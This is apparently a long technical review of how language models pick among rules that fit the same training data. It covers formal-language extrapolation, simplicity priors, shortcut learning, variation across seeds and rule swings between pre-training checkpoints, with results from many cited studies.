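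Breaking other rules raises the loss more. A model that learned the order rule of a^n b^n but guessed the number of b's independently of the number of a's would lose roughly another ln 128 nats per string. Its loss would double from 0.019 to about 0.038, which would be easy to notice. The size of the increase depends on how many strings the rule excludes, not on how important people consider the rule.

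In the second language, where strings consist of b's followed by an even number of a's, the parity error does show up in the loss. The LSTM completed all ordinary prompts with an even number of a's, while the Transformer did so for only 16 percent. The LSTM's loss was 0.037 and the Transformer's was 0.039. That difference is about what ignoring parity should add, and the losses hardly varied between seeds. But a developer who saw only the two losses could not tell whether the extra 0.002 came from one broken rule or from a slightly worse fit everywhere.

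### Weaknesses of the comparison

Mészáros and colleagues report the lowest test loss and the highest rule-following scores from each run, because tiny changes in loss can accompany large changes in behaviour. The loss and the scores may therefore come from different checkpoints, and the scores are probably higher than those of a checkpoint chosen at random. Their Transformers averaged 66 percent on a^n b^n, more than the best of the 20 ordinary runs in the earlier experiment. Reporting the highest scores may be one reason for this, but their models also had seven layers instead of five. Picking the highest score also favours architectures whose behaviour fluctuates more during training.

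Results vary widely between seeds. On a^n b^n, the gap between the Transformer and the LSTM is 28 percentage points, but the standard deviations are 16 and 21 points, and each average comes from only five runs. On the first even-count language, the Transformer's score after rule-breaking prompts averages 45 percent with a standard deviation of 46 points, so some runs must have kept the rule nearly always and others almost never. This variation makes the ranking of architectures less certain, but it is also evidence that training with a different seed can produce a different rule.

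The scores also depend on how the text is generated. Those in the table come from greedy decoding, in which the model always adds its most probable token. When Mészáros and colleagues drew tokens at random according to the model's probabilities, the LSTM appeared to do best overall. Greedy decoding may also help explain the Transformer's 39 percent on ordinary even-count prompts. A model that ignored parity but ended its strings should be right about half the time. But the end marker is seldom the most probable next token in this language, so some models may rarely have finished a string.

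The percentages are not comparable across languages. A model that stops immediately would score 50 percent on the first language and 27.5 percent on a^n b^n, but zero on a^n b^n c^n, because the prompts there have five letters, which cannot be divided equally among a, b and c. In the two bracket languages, the model only has to close a single square bracket. Scoring 19 percent on a^n b^n c^n may therefore be harder than scoring 54 percent on nested brackets.

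For comparison with humans, a small study showed 14 people three examples from a^n b^n and asked them to complete prompts such as baa and abaa as they saw fit. They restored equal counts in 42 percent of their answers and kept b's after a's within their own additions in 62 percent. The group was not representative, and the prompts were shorter than those the models received, so the results provide little evidence about whether people or Transformers extrapolate better. They do suggest that people who see the same few examples don't all infer the same rule, and there is no obviously correct answer by which to judge people or Transformers.

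All of these models are tiny compared with commercial ones, and Mészáros and colleagues acknowledge that their languages are far from natural text. Making the Transformer larger did not noticeably improve its results on the two even-count languages, but the largest version they tried was still very small.

### Low test loss from repeated strings

In a^n b^n, every test string also occurred in training, but the conclusions do not depend on that. In other experiments, the same kind of overlap can make a model appear to have learned a rule when it has mostly memorised strings. This is part of a dispute about a method for teaching networks to learn languages quickly. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2023) first trained an LSTM on many artificial languages, adjusting its starting parameters so that it would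 need few examples to learn the next one. They then tested it on 56 new languages. It needed about as many examples as a program that searches for explicit rules, whereas an ordinary LSTM needed about ten times as many.

In *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"*, Tarshish and colleagues (2026) trained one of the published networks on 10 or 100 strings from each of the 56 languages, for more rounds than McCoy and Griffiths had used. They measured its loss on a million test strings per language. As training went on, test loss rose in languages where few of the test strings had appeared in training and stayed low where most of them had. Across the languages, the correlation between the share of test strings that had appeared in training and the final test loss was −0.75 with 10 training strings and −0.65 with 100.

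One of the languages consists of strings of a's whose length is a power of two. This is one of the more complex rules, yet the network's test loss was low. The million test strings included only 10 different strings, and nearly 96 percent of the million were "a" or "aa", which were both in the training set. A much simpler language requires only that a string begin with a and end with b. Its test set had 13,717 different strings, 6 of which were among the 10 training strings, and the test loss rose. Judged by loss alone, the network seemed to have learned the complex rule but not the simple one.

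Some correlation between overlap and loss would probably appear even without memorisation. A source that keeps producing the same few strings has low entropy, so even a perfect model would have a lower loss on it than on a varied source. The rise in test loss during training is stronger evidence of memorisation, because the entropy of a language does not change from one round to the next.

McCoy and Griffiths noted that testing a network on familiar data reveals little about its inductive bias. They trained their network and an ordinary LSTM on 8.5 million words that parents had spoken to children, and the perplexities on held-out sentences were 19.67 and 19.75, a difference of 0.004 nats per token. They pointed out that with so much training data, the starting parameters can have little effect on performance on similar sentences. But on sentences built to test repeated structures, such as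 "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen", their network handled deep repetition better in most of twelve comparisons.

### Counting beyond the usual lengths

McCoy and Griffiths scored each network by comparing its most probable strings with the artificial language's most frequent strings, up to 25 of them. For a^n b^n, these range from ab to 25 a's followed by 25 b's, and the networks had seen many of them. Well and colleagues instead tested every n up to 1,000 and checked whether the network predicted the end of the string at the right position and nowhere else. Their results for a^n b^n c^n were as follows.

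| Training strings | Largest n in training | Test loss | Largest n with the end in the right place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11 | 0.211 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.217 | 38 |
| 10,000 | 27 | 0.214 | 66 |
| 100,000 | 30 | 0.213 | 82 |

The loss barely changes from row to row, and it is lowest for the network that fails first. The source produces strings with n above 15 only about 0.2 percent of the time, so a network can lose count there with little effect on the average loss. All four losses are also clearly above the minimum of 0.191. The networks' mistakes on common strings probably account for most of that gap, and the differences between the four losses are little help in judging how far each network can count. The table uses a single set of starting parameters, so the exact limits could well differ for another network.

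An LSTM can count correctly for any n. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) showed this in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* by setting the parameters of one by hand. One of its three memory cells adds 1 for every a and subtracts 1 for every b, and the network predicts the end of the string when the count reaches zero. They also trained networks of the same size in the ordinary way, using 3,360 combinations of settings and seeds, and compared the best of these with the hand-set network.

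Both networks had a loss of 0.358 on the training strings. In a test with every n from 1 to 1,500, the hand-built network predicted all of the predictable tokens correctly, while the trained network got 77.3 percent of them right. The trained network had also learned to count, but its counter drifted slightly, and from n = 73 it accepted strings with one b too few. Lan and colleagues trained another network without stopping early. Its training loss was 0.357, lower than the hand-built network's, because it had also fitted accidental frequencies in the training sample. In the test, it predicted 65 percent of the predictable tokens correctly.

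Lan and colleagues trained the networks on strings up to n = 21 and chose the best one using a validation set that covered every n from 22 to 71. The chosen network counted correctly on every validation string but failed at n = 73, two past the longest. The closeness of the failure to the end of the validation range may be a coincidence, since the validation loss gave very little weight to long strings. The source produces a string with n of 73 or more only about once in 200 billion draws, so a random validation sample of any practical size would almost certainly have missed the error.

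## What decides which rule a model learns when the data fit more than one?

When many models fit the data, a learner's inductive bias makes training more likely to end with some of them than others. This bias can come from the architecture, the training method, or earlier training, and even a model with two parameters has one. Suppose the model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example has x₁ = x₂ = 1 and a target of 2. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit this example perfectly. Gradient descent starting from zero always changes both weights by the same amount, so it ends at w₁ = w₂ = 1. For the new input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, this solution predicts 1, while the weights 2 and 0, which also fit the training example, predict 2.

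*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026), a philosophical paper on why neural networks generalise, cites the general version of this result: in linear models with more weights than examples, the usual training method finds the solution with the smallest weights among those that fit the data. Nothing so exact is known about Transformers, so researchers propose broader tendencies and test them in experiments. The most common proposal is a simplicity bias, a tendency to learn simple rules rather than complicated ones.

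### A prior that favours short programs

Mészáros and colleagues ask what an ideal learner should do with a prompt such as abaa, which the training data rule out. They adapt a theory of prediction by Ray Solomonoff, a founder of algorithmic information theory. The ideal learner considers every model that a computer program could implement, gives each a weight, and averages their predictions:

P(next token) = Σ wᵢ · pᵢ(next token | prompt)

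wᵢ is proportional to 2^(−Kᵢ) · pᵢ(D)

Here pᵢ stands for the probabilities of candidate model i, D is the training data, and Kᵢ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes those probabilities. The factor 2^(−Kᵢ) is the prior weight, which halves with each extra bit of program length. The factor pᵢ(D) raises the weight of models that predict the training data well.

Data can overcome the prior only where the candidates predict the data differently. For the coin-tossing source for a^n b^n, a candidate that follows the order rule but ignores the counts needs an average of 2 more bits per string than a perfect model, so each string reduces its relative weight by a factor of about 4. If its program is 40 bits shorter, its prior weight is 2^40 times larger, and it takes about 20 strings to cancel that advantage.

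In contrast, each training string has the same probability under the balancing procedure as under the opening-run procedure. If the balancing procedure had a program 3 bits shorter, its weight would be 8 times that of the opening-run procedure before training, and still would be after a trillion strings. With only these two candidates, the ideal learner would add bb to abaa with probability 8/9. It isn't obvious which procedure has the shorter program, since the balancing procedure must determine which letter to add and the opening-run procedure must detect where the first b occurs.

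In Solomonoff's original theory, the prior weights stop mattering in the long run because the learner only predicts further text from the source that produced the earlier text. Mészáros and colleagues separate the training data from the prompt and define each candidate by its predictions after every prompt, including impossible ones, so the data never determine some of those predictions. Nobody can run this ideal learner, because no program can compute K for every candidate. Its inventors offer it as a standard for judging practical models.

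### Which rule comes first in training

If training resembles this ideal, a model should learn simple rules before complicated ones. Mészáros and colleagues tested this by following a Transformer as it learned a^n b^n. They periodically computed its probability for each of the 256 possible eight-letter strings. The untrained model spread its probability roughly evenly. After 600 passes through the training data, it had begun to favour strings with all a's before all b's, whether or not the counts were equal. By the end, nearly all the probability was on aaaabbbb, the only one of the 256 that obeys both rules. An LSTM learned the rules in the same order but with less time between them, while Mamba favoured ordered strings even before training.

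The researchers attribute this order of learning to simplicity, since a program that puts a's before b's is shorter than one that also counts. But learning the order rule also reduces loss more. Only 9 of the 256 strings obey it, while 70 have equal counts. Compared with a model that spreads its probability evenly over all 256, a model that knows only the order rule saves ln(256/9), or 3.3 nats per string, and one that knows only the equal-counts rule saves 1.3 nats. The difference is much greater for longer strings. A learner that reduced its loss as fast as possible would therefore also learn the order rule first, however long the programs are. The published curves also come from a single run of each architecture. They are compatible with a simplicity bias but are weak evidence for it.

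### Simplicity can favour the shortcut or the intended rule

Some researchers credit simplicity bias with making neural networks generalise well, and others blame it for shortcuts. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain how both can be right. They treat learning as data compression. To send someone the labels of N training examples, one can send a model and then whatever extra information is needed to correct its predictions. Leaving out the entropy of the labels, which is the same for every model, the cost in bits is

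L + N · KL

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the model, and KL is its KL divergence, here in extra bits per example. With few examples, L dominates and a crude but short rule is cheapest. With many examples, accuracy matters more.

The experiments used pictures of handwritten digits, and the task was to tell whether a digit was smaller or greater than 5. The intended cue was the digit's shape. Colour was simpler but less reliable, and a set of small watermarks was more reliable but harder to learn. Colour and the watermarks both depended on which part of the data a picture came from, so they could fail on new pictures.

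| Cue | Bits to describe | Extra bits per example | Cheapest for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1,000 | 0.5 | fewer than 10,000 examples |
| Shape | 5,000 | 0.1 | 10,000 to 450,000 examples |
| Watermarks | 50,000 | 0 | more than 450,000 examples |

These numbers are invented, but the image classifiers that Marty and colleagues studied behaved this way. In one set of experiments, the networks switched from colour to shape as the training set grew, and in another they switched from shape to watermarks. The correlation between the predicted and observed switching points was 0.976. Simplicity bias favoured colour, the shortcut, in the first set. In the second it favoured shape, the intended rule, so more data made the networks less robust. It's unclear how precisely the result carries over to language models, because the study used image classifiers and the theory predicts abrupt switches where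 the networks changed gradually.

When rival rules fit the training distribution equally well, they have the same loss per example, so the rule with the shorter description is favored however many training examples there are. More data from the same source can correct a shortcut only if the shortcut sometimes fails on that source.

The meaning of "simple" remains open. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that a model's description length depends on the language used to describe it, so a rule that is short in one language can be long in another. They know of no theorem that links the simplicity of an individual model, in any of the usual senses, to good generalisation. The classical theorems are about the size and flexibility of the whole class of models a learner chooses from.

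One theorem may look like a counterexample. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, restate a standard bound for a rule that fits all n training examples and has a description of k bits. With probability 1 − δ, its error rate on new examples from the same source is at most

(k · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

For a rule of 1,000 bits, 100,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.7 percent. It holds for any description language fixed before seeing the data, even one that gives convoluted rules short descriptions, because at most 2^k rules can have descriptions of k bits or fewer. The bound is therefore consistent with the argument of Sterkenburg and colleagues, and its guarantee does not extend to off-distribution inputs.

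Marty and colleagues measure simplicity on the learner itself, so they don't have to choose a language. They train a network on data in which only one cue is informative and count the excess loss it accumulates before it has learned the cue. In this sense, a rule is simple if the network learns it from few examples. Simplicity therefore depends on the architecture, the training method and any earlier training, which could make a complicated rule easy to learn. So a developer can't judge a rule's simplicity just by reading a description of it in English.

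### How varied data make shortcuts expensive

The training data can influence which of two rules a model learns even if both fit the data perfectly. Yang and colleagues consider the task of recognising strings of the form 0^n 1^n. If the training set contains all strings of up to four digits, the only positive examples are 01 and 0011, and a list of these two may have a shorter description than a rule that counts. With strings of up to 200 digits, the list would need 100 entries, while the counting rule would stay the same.

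Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, observed a similar effect in Transformers they trained from scratch. Each prompt had an example of three tokens followed by two more, and the model had to supply the sixth. If the example had the pattern ABA, as in "cat dog cat", the right continuation of "sun map" was "sun". If it had the pattern ABB, as in "cat dog dog", the answer was "map". The researchers used arbitrary symbols instead of these words and drew new ones for every prompt.

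In one version of the training data, half of the vocabulary appeared only in the A role and the other half only in the B role. A model could then recognise the pattern from the third token alone, without comparing it with the first two. To find out whether models did this, Li and Webb tested them on the same patterns with the two halves of the vocabulary swapped. This is a conflict test, meaning that the rival rules give different answers on its inputs.

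Models with a vocabulary of 100 tokens scored almost perfectly on ordinary prompts but failed the reversed test, while models with larger vocabularies passed both. The shortcut would have been right on every training prompt in either case. But it requires a model to store the role of each token, which takes about 100 bits for 100 tokens and 10,000 bits for 10,000, whereas a rule that compares tokens doesn't get longer as the vocabulary grows. We would expect this result from a bias towards short descriptions, which favours the intended rule when the vocabulary is large.

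Li and Webb also took the average difference between a model's internal activity on ABA and ABB examples, added it at the third token, and counted how often the model switched to the other pattern's answer. A high rate suggests that the model represents the pattern itself and not just particular tokens. The rate was 98 percent when no token had a fixed role and near zero when all did. With no fixed roles, the rate also depended on vocabulary size. It was 5 percent for a vocabulary of 100 and close to 100 percent for vocabularies of 500 or more. Training on ten patterns instead of two raised the rate from 5 to 95 percent at a vocabulary of 100. These figures are for models that had only just learned the task, and some with small vocabularies changed their method much later in training.

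Architecture mattered little in this experiment. A plain network without attention, the mechanism Transformers use to relate tokens to one another, showed the same dependence on vocabulary and fixed roles, although it needed about twice as many training steps. But in the a^n b^n experiments, different architectures trained on the same strings extrapolated differently. The two findings are compatible if architecture matters most when the data don't clearly favor one rule.

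Model size affected which method the Transformer learned first. With a vocabulary of 50, a Transformer with 86 million parameters first learned a method based on token statistics, and its switching rate was zero when it reached high accuracy. A Transformer with half a million parameters had a switching rate of 96 percent when it reached high accuracy. Li and Webb suggest that the small model lacked the capacity to learn the statistical method. If so, a larger model can be more prone to a shortcut because it has the capacity to learn it.

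A developer could deliberately use the data to influence which rule a model learns. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) proposes training a small model briefly to find the examples that contain an easy cue, then repeating or rephrasing the difficult ones in the main training set. In ordinary text, the easy cue may be a familiar phrase that is enough to predict the next token, so the loss drops even if the model has learned nothing deeper. The paper reports that the method lowers validation loss, but this doesn't establish that the model has replaced a shortcut with the intended rule. Establishing that would take a conflict test.

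### Hiding irrelevant context

The context a model is given during training also affects which rules it can learn. Yang and colleagues compared two ways of training the same six-layer Transformer to evaluate expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), with all results reduced to their last digit. Here double(2) is 4, the square of 4 ends in 6, and adding 1 gives 7. One model used chain-of-thought, writing out its intermediate steps, and its context held the whole record of the calculation at every step. The other was a recursive model, which opens a new context for each subproblem, solves it there and passes only the answer back.

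The chain-of-thought model could follow the intended rule. Yang and colleagues prove that a slightly larger Transformer can reconstruct the current subproblem from the full record and then do exactly what the recursive model does. On expressions like those in training, both models became almost perfect given enough data, and the chain-of-thought model was slightly more accurate per token. But on calculations up to 25 percent longer than any in training, the chain-of-thought model got 79 percent right and the recursive model 99 percent. At 2 to 2.5 times the training length, the recursive model still got 99 percent right, while the chain-of-thought model got 11 percent, about what guessing a digit would give.

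The researchers also planted six shortcuts, because errors on long calculations do not show which rule a model has learned. Each shortcut was a cue in the full record that always agreed with the answer in training. The recursive model had no access to these cues. The researchers then broke the link between the cue and the answer.

| Planted cue | Chain-of-thought accuracy, link intact | Chain-of-thought accuracy, link broken | Chain-of-thought answers that followed the cue | Recursive accuracy, link broken |
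|---|---|---|---|---|
| An earlier result equal to the answer | 100% | 7% | 93% | 87% |
| A hidden intermediate value | 99.7% | 0.3% | 99% | 86% |
| A combination of distant results | 100% | 10% | 88% | 96% |
| A combination of results near the answer | 100% | 1% | 80% | 99.7% |
| Results weighted by position | 100% | 15% | 70% | 97% |
| Whether the answer's position is odd or even | 100% | 10% | 90% | 99.7% |

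The chain-of-thought model had learned the shortcut in all six cases, although the intended rule fitted the training data just as well. Yang and colleagues explain this by simplicity, since copying a visible value has a shorter description than computing it. They also prove that a rule for the full record must answer at least one training subproblem wrongly when that subproblem is given alone, if the rule fits the training data and is shorter than every fitting rule that reads only the current subproblem. If it answered them all correctly, it would itself be a fitting rule for isolated subproblems, so it could not be shorter than every such rule.

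The experiment shows that the model used the cues, but the researchers did not measure how long either rule was for the trained networks, so simplicity is only an inferred explanation. Isolating the subproblem also worked because they knew which context was irrelevant. The recursive model would still receive a misleading cue inside the subproblem, and hiding context that a task needs would make the task impossible.

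### Variation between training runs

Models whose training differs only in the random seed can learn different rules in natural language too. The classic demonstration is *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, in which McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) took BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, and fine-tuned it 100 times (trained it further on a specific task). The runs differed only in the starting weights of a small added output layer and in the order of the training examples.

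The task was to decide whether one sentence implies another. On the standard test, which resembled the training data, all 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent, and any two models agreed on 93 percent of answers on average. The researchers then used a conflict test called HANS, which includes pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". These sentences share all their words, but the first does not imply the second. A model that relies on shared words will wrongly answer that the first implies the second. Guessing would score 50 percent on these items.

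| Test items | Lowest of 100 runs | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% |
| Misleading shared words, all types | 5% | 55% | 28% |
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Misleading phrase, as in "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Passive sentences | 0% | 4% | 1% |

A developer who picked the model with the best standard score would have had little idea how it handled swapped subjects and objects. The standard scores are accuracies, but held-out loss has the same problem.

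Results were fairly consistent across runs in five of the test's six main categories, and every run failed on passive sentences. Even the best run scored only 66 percent on swapped subjects and objects. All the models tended strongly to rely on superficial cues, and the seed determined how far they departed from this tendency on certain constructions. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can end in any of many solutions when a network's inductive bias is too weak to favor one, so small accidents determine the outcome. They propose using either models with stronger biases or training data that cover more kinds of sentences.

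According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues found in 2022 that, among these 100 models, those that handled misleading shared words relatively well lie in separate basins of the loss from those that failed badly, almost without exception. A basin is a region of parameter settings with low loss, surrounded by settings with higher loss. This suggests that the runs fell into two groups with different strategies, and that a model could not move gradually from one strategy to the other without its loss rising along the way.

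*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) examined how much runs differ on ordinary data. It fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The smaller model's error rates had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points, but most of this came from the choice of test examples. On an unlimited test set, the standard deviation would be an estimated 0.21 points. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so its runs differed substantially even on ordinary examples. McCoy and colleagues used the smaller model, and much of the narrow spread in their standard scores may also have come from the choice of test examples. Their standard deviation of 17 points on swapped subjects and objects is far too large to be explained that way.

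### Is any off-distribution completion correct?

The sentence pairs in HANS have correct answers because English speakers know what the sentences mean. A developer who wants equal counts in every string also has a standard for judging completions of abaa. Neither standard comes from the training data, so a learner that has only the data can't be expected to find it.

Another possible standard is the process that produced the data. Mészáros and colleagues imagine that Bob has a language model and publishes texts from it. Charlie changes one of these texts into something that Bob's model would never write, and Alice, who has seen only the published texts, must predict how Bob's model would continue the changed text. This question has a correct answer, because Bob's model assigns probabilities to continuations of any prompt. Alice can't work it out from the published texts, however many she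 reads, so her prediction can only be more or less reasonable given a prior over the models Bob might have. If the strings come from a written definition instead, there may be no model to consult, and then the question has no such answer.

How much weight a prior deserves depends on how much simpler one rule is than another. Changing the programming language can change the length of the shortest program for a rule, but by no more than the length of a translator between the two languages. If one rule's program is shorter by far more than that, the choice of language will not reverse the ranking. If the difference is only a few bits, as it may be for the balancing and opening-run procedures, the ranking can depend on the language.

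Human judgement does not provide an obvious neutral prior either. In the pilot study by Mészáros and colleagues, participants also saw the strings baba, baa and babbaaa, which all start with b and have an even number of a's. They then completed strings that started with a, and made the number of a's even in 65 percent of their answers, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

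## Can the learned rule change while the loss keeps falling?

A model can also alternate between competing rules within a single training run. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested successive checkpoints of four language models. On certain prompts, the models switched suddenly from one rule to another and back, while their loss and their scores on ordinary benchmarks looked stable.

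### Sudden swings in OLMo3 and Apertus

The four models were OLMo3 with 7 and 32 billion parameters and Apertus with 8 and 70 billion. Their developers published the training data and intermediate checkpoints, hundreds for OLMo3 and just over 40 for Apertus. Wen and colleagues used only checkpoints from pre-training, the first stage, in which these models learned from general text in random order. All four were trained on at least nine times as much data as the usual formula recommends for their size, so undertraining cannot explain the results.

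The researchers wrote six kinds of test. In each, a superficial pattern or habit suggests one answer and the actual task requires another.

| What the prompt contains | Test question | Surface answer | Intended answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews with the labels "positive" and "negative" swapped | "a smile on your face" | positive | negative |
| Four solved equations, all with the solution 83 | −25 = −41 + a | 83 | 16 |
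| 32 solved sums whose answers run from 1 to 32 | 68 − 62 | 33 | 6 |
| Claims that are obviously true or obviously false | Does a day on Mercury last longer than its year? | no | yes |
| No examples | A bat and a ball cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1.00 more. What does the ball cost? | $0.10 | $0.05 |
| About 90 innocuous facts about an unnamed person, in this case Hitler | Who is your doctor? | none defined | Theo Morell |

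A shortened version of the third test gives three solved sums: 8 − 7 = 1, 1 + 1 = 2 and 192 − 189 = 3. It then asks for 68 − 60. The three answers are correct, but they also form the sequence 1, 2, 3. A model that continues the sequence answers 4, and a model that does the subtraction answers 8. The real test has 32 solved sums, so continuing the sequence gives 33.

OLMo3 32B answered 81 percent of these questions correctly after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0 percent after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7 percent after 2.21 trillion. Each score is an average over four random selections of worked examples, so the model scored 0 percent with all four at 2.19 trillion tokens.

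The other tests produced similar swings. From 2 trillion tokens onwards, OLMo3 32B named Hitler from the list of facts about 90 percent of the time, but its accuracy on follow-up questions, such as the doctor's name, moved between 20 and 95 percent at neighbouring checkpoints. Each person has only five questions, so a change on one can move the score by 20 points. The smaller OLMo3 model was steadier on some tests because it nearly always gave the surface answer. When the worked examples all had the same answer, its letter-counting accuracy stayed near zero throughout pre-training.

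In the a^n b^n experiments, the training data left open how to continue an impossible prompt. In these tests, the worked examples leave open which procedure to use, and the pre-training data presumably contain both numbered sequences and subtraction. OLMo3 32B could probably still subtract at 2.19 trillion tokens, since its scores on ordinary mathematical word problems remained stable, but the procedure that determined its answer when the two conflicted had changed.

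### Noise, metrics and single training steps

Wen and colleagues tested several other explanations, including that the checkpoints varied in quality. If they did, scores on ordinary tests should swing too, but scores stayed stable on ten common datasets in the same format, covering sentiment, topics, mathematics and general knowledge. These included sentiment tests with the correct labels, so the models could still recognise a favourable review.

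A model might also fail a test only because its answer isn't in the expected form. In every test except the one on historical figures, the researchers therefore compared the model's probabilities for the surface answer and the intended answer instead of having it write an answer.

The swings in accuracy do not seem to come from the choice of metric, because the difference between the probabilities of the two answers swung as well. If the probability of the intended answer slipped from 51 to 49 percent on every question, accuracy would fall from 100 percent to zero although the model had hardly changed, but the difference between the probabilities would barely move.

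The fourth explanation was that training is unstable from one step to the next. The researchers trained OLMo3 32B checkpoints for one more step on random documents. The answer probabilities hardly changed, even at a very high learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters). This rules out a model that flips with every batch of text, but not a slower drift. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' report, each training step of the 32B model used about 8.4 million tokens. The 20 billion tokens between neighbouring checkpoints are therefore about 2,400 steps.

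If the parameters were circling a good solution, the average of several checkpoints should be close to it. Averaging five consecutive checkpoints made the swings smaller but did not remove them.

### Do the rules compete for capacity?

Wen and colleagues suggest that general procedures compete for a model's limited capacity with shallow ones learned early in training. In their first account, a post from May 2026, they wrote that the data in each stretch of training "decides" which kind wins. In the September paper, they wrote more cautiously that the data "may decide" this.

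The idea of competition for capacity comes from Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. They mixed invented biographies into web text and tested whether models could recall the facts. Models with 410 million parameters recalled almost none of the facts when biographies made up 30 percent of the data or less, but about 80 percent of them when biographies made up 40 percent. Gu and colleagues attribute this jump to limited capacity. A model lowers its loss most by learning whatever reduces loss most per unit of capacity, so a small change in the mixture can make a whole body of facts worth learning.

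That experiment compares separate models trained on different mixtures, whereas OLMo3 learned from one shuffled mixture throughout. In shuffled data, the amount of a common kind of text varies little from one stretch to the next, but the amount of a rare kind can vary much more. If documents average 1,000 tokens, 20 billion tokens contain 20 million documents. A kind of document that makes up 1 percent of the data would appear about 200,000 times, give or take 0.2 percent. One that makes up a millionth of the data would appear about 20 times, give or take 22 percent. If the data cause the swings, the reason is probably rare texts or the order in which texts arrive.

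Wen and colleagues have some direct evidence that data matter. They continued training an intermediate OLMo3 32B checkpoint on three selections of its pre-training data and tracked its answers to the sums. With randomly chosen data, the swings continued. With data that had favoured either the surface pattern or real arithmetic in the original run, the model settled on whichever one the data had favoured. This small experiment, on a single test, shows that the choice of data can influence which procedure the model settles on, but it does not show that the two procedures compete for capacity. The larger models' advantage is consistent with such competition, although it disappeared when the researchers compared models that had used equal computing power.

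Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, found similar instability in small Transformers trained to turn statements into questions, a task for which both rival rules were known. One rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the other moves the main clause's auxiliary. Both turn "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", only the main-clause rule gives a correct question. The first-auxiliary rule gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

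All the question examples in training fitted both rules. Accuracy on ordinary test questions was perfect in every run, and the training loss was stable. But on sentences where the two rules gave different answers, accuracy in some runs kept rising and falling over 300,000 training steps. Runs that were stable on these sentences ended at either 100 or 0 percent, meaning the model consistently followed one rule.

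Qin and colleagues could influence which rule the model learned through a second task, in which it only had to repeat a statement. Statements with an extra clause, such as "who doesn't sing", in the middle made the main-clause rule more likely, while statements with the extra clause at the end made the first-verb rule more likely. When the training set contained both kinds, some runs settled on one rule, some on the other, and some on neither, depending on the random seed. This is good evidence that conflicting influences in the data can keep two rules in competition, though the researchers did not test whether limited capacity was the reason.

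### A temporary dip in Pythia

In another case, researchers have identified some of the components involved. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, studied Pythia, a family of open models with checkpoints from throughout training. Each of their prompts mentions one name twice and another once, and the right continuation is the name mentioned once. In one prompt, Mary and John go to a store, and the text ends with "John gave a drink to", so the right continuation is "Mary". They measured how often the model gave the right name a higher probability than the repeated one, so guessing would score 50 percent.

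Pythia 160M, which has 160 million parameters, started near 50 percent, fell to 31.7 percent at step 2,000 and later rose to almost 100 percent. Over the same period, its loss on a fixed sample of text fell steadily.

| Training step | Loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.73 |
| 2,000 | 3.14 |
| 3,000 | 2.96 |
| 5,000 | 2.80 |
| 10,000 | 2.68 |

The dip appeared in all nine further runs, which used different seeds, data orders or starting parameters, and its low point averaged 27.7 percent. It is therefore a regular stage in this model's training, unlike the irregular swings in OLMo3.

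The dip concerns the relative probabilities of the two names. At step 2,000, the repeated name had a probability of 2.4 percent and the right name 1.2 percent. On nearly 99 percent of prompts, neither was the most probable next token, so a user would rarely have seen the model write the wrong name.

Dahiya and Blondin traced the dip to attention heads, the Transformer components that carry information from one position in the text to another. At step 2,000, some heads were already copying the repeated name to the end of the prompt. When they replaced the output of these heads with an average from prompts without a repeated name, the odds of the right name over the repeated one rose by a factor of about 2.2. In the fully trained model, another head lowers the probability of the repeated name. The share of this head's attention that went to the name's second mention rose from less than 1 percent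 at step 2,000 to 85 percent at step 3,000.

The researchers then copied the head's final parameters into the model from step 2,000 and left everything else unchanged. Accuracy rose from 31.7 to 68.7 percent. So the model got worse at the task because it learned to copy names before it learned when not to. This explanation is incomplete, because the transplant closed only about a third of the gap to the final model and it is still unclear why copying develops first.

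Results on other tasks were mixed. On prompts containing two facts followed by a question about the first, accuracy fell from 56.7 to 8.3 percent before rising to 91.7. There was no comparable reversal on a test of subject-verb agreement.

### How a behaviour can worsen while the average improves

Dahiya and Blondin also reproduced the dip in an artificial task with two rules. Each example has three symbols. Usually all three are different, and the right answer is the third. In a small share of examples, the third symbol repeats the first, and the right answer is the second. Accuracy on these rarer examples fell below chance at some point in all ten training runs.

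A model can reduce its loss by learning only the common rule. Suppose there are 50 symbols, and in 95 percent of examples the rule is to copy the last symbol. An untrained model that gives every symbol the same probability has a loss of ln 50, or 3.91 nats, both on these examples and on the exceptions. Suppose the model then learns only to copy, so it assigns the last symbol a probability of 95 percent and splits the rest equally among the other 49.

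| | Share of examples | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 95% | 3.91 | 0.05 |
| Rarer rule | 5% | 3.91 | 6.89 |
| All examples | 100% | 3.91 | 0.39 |

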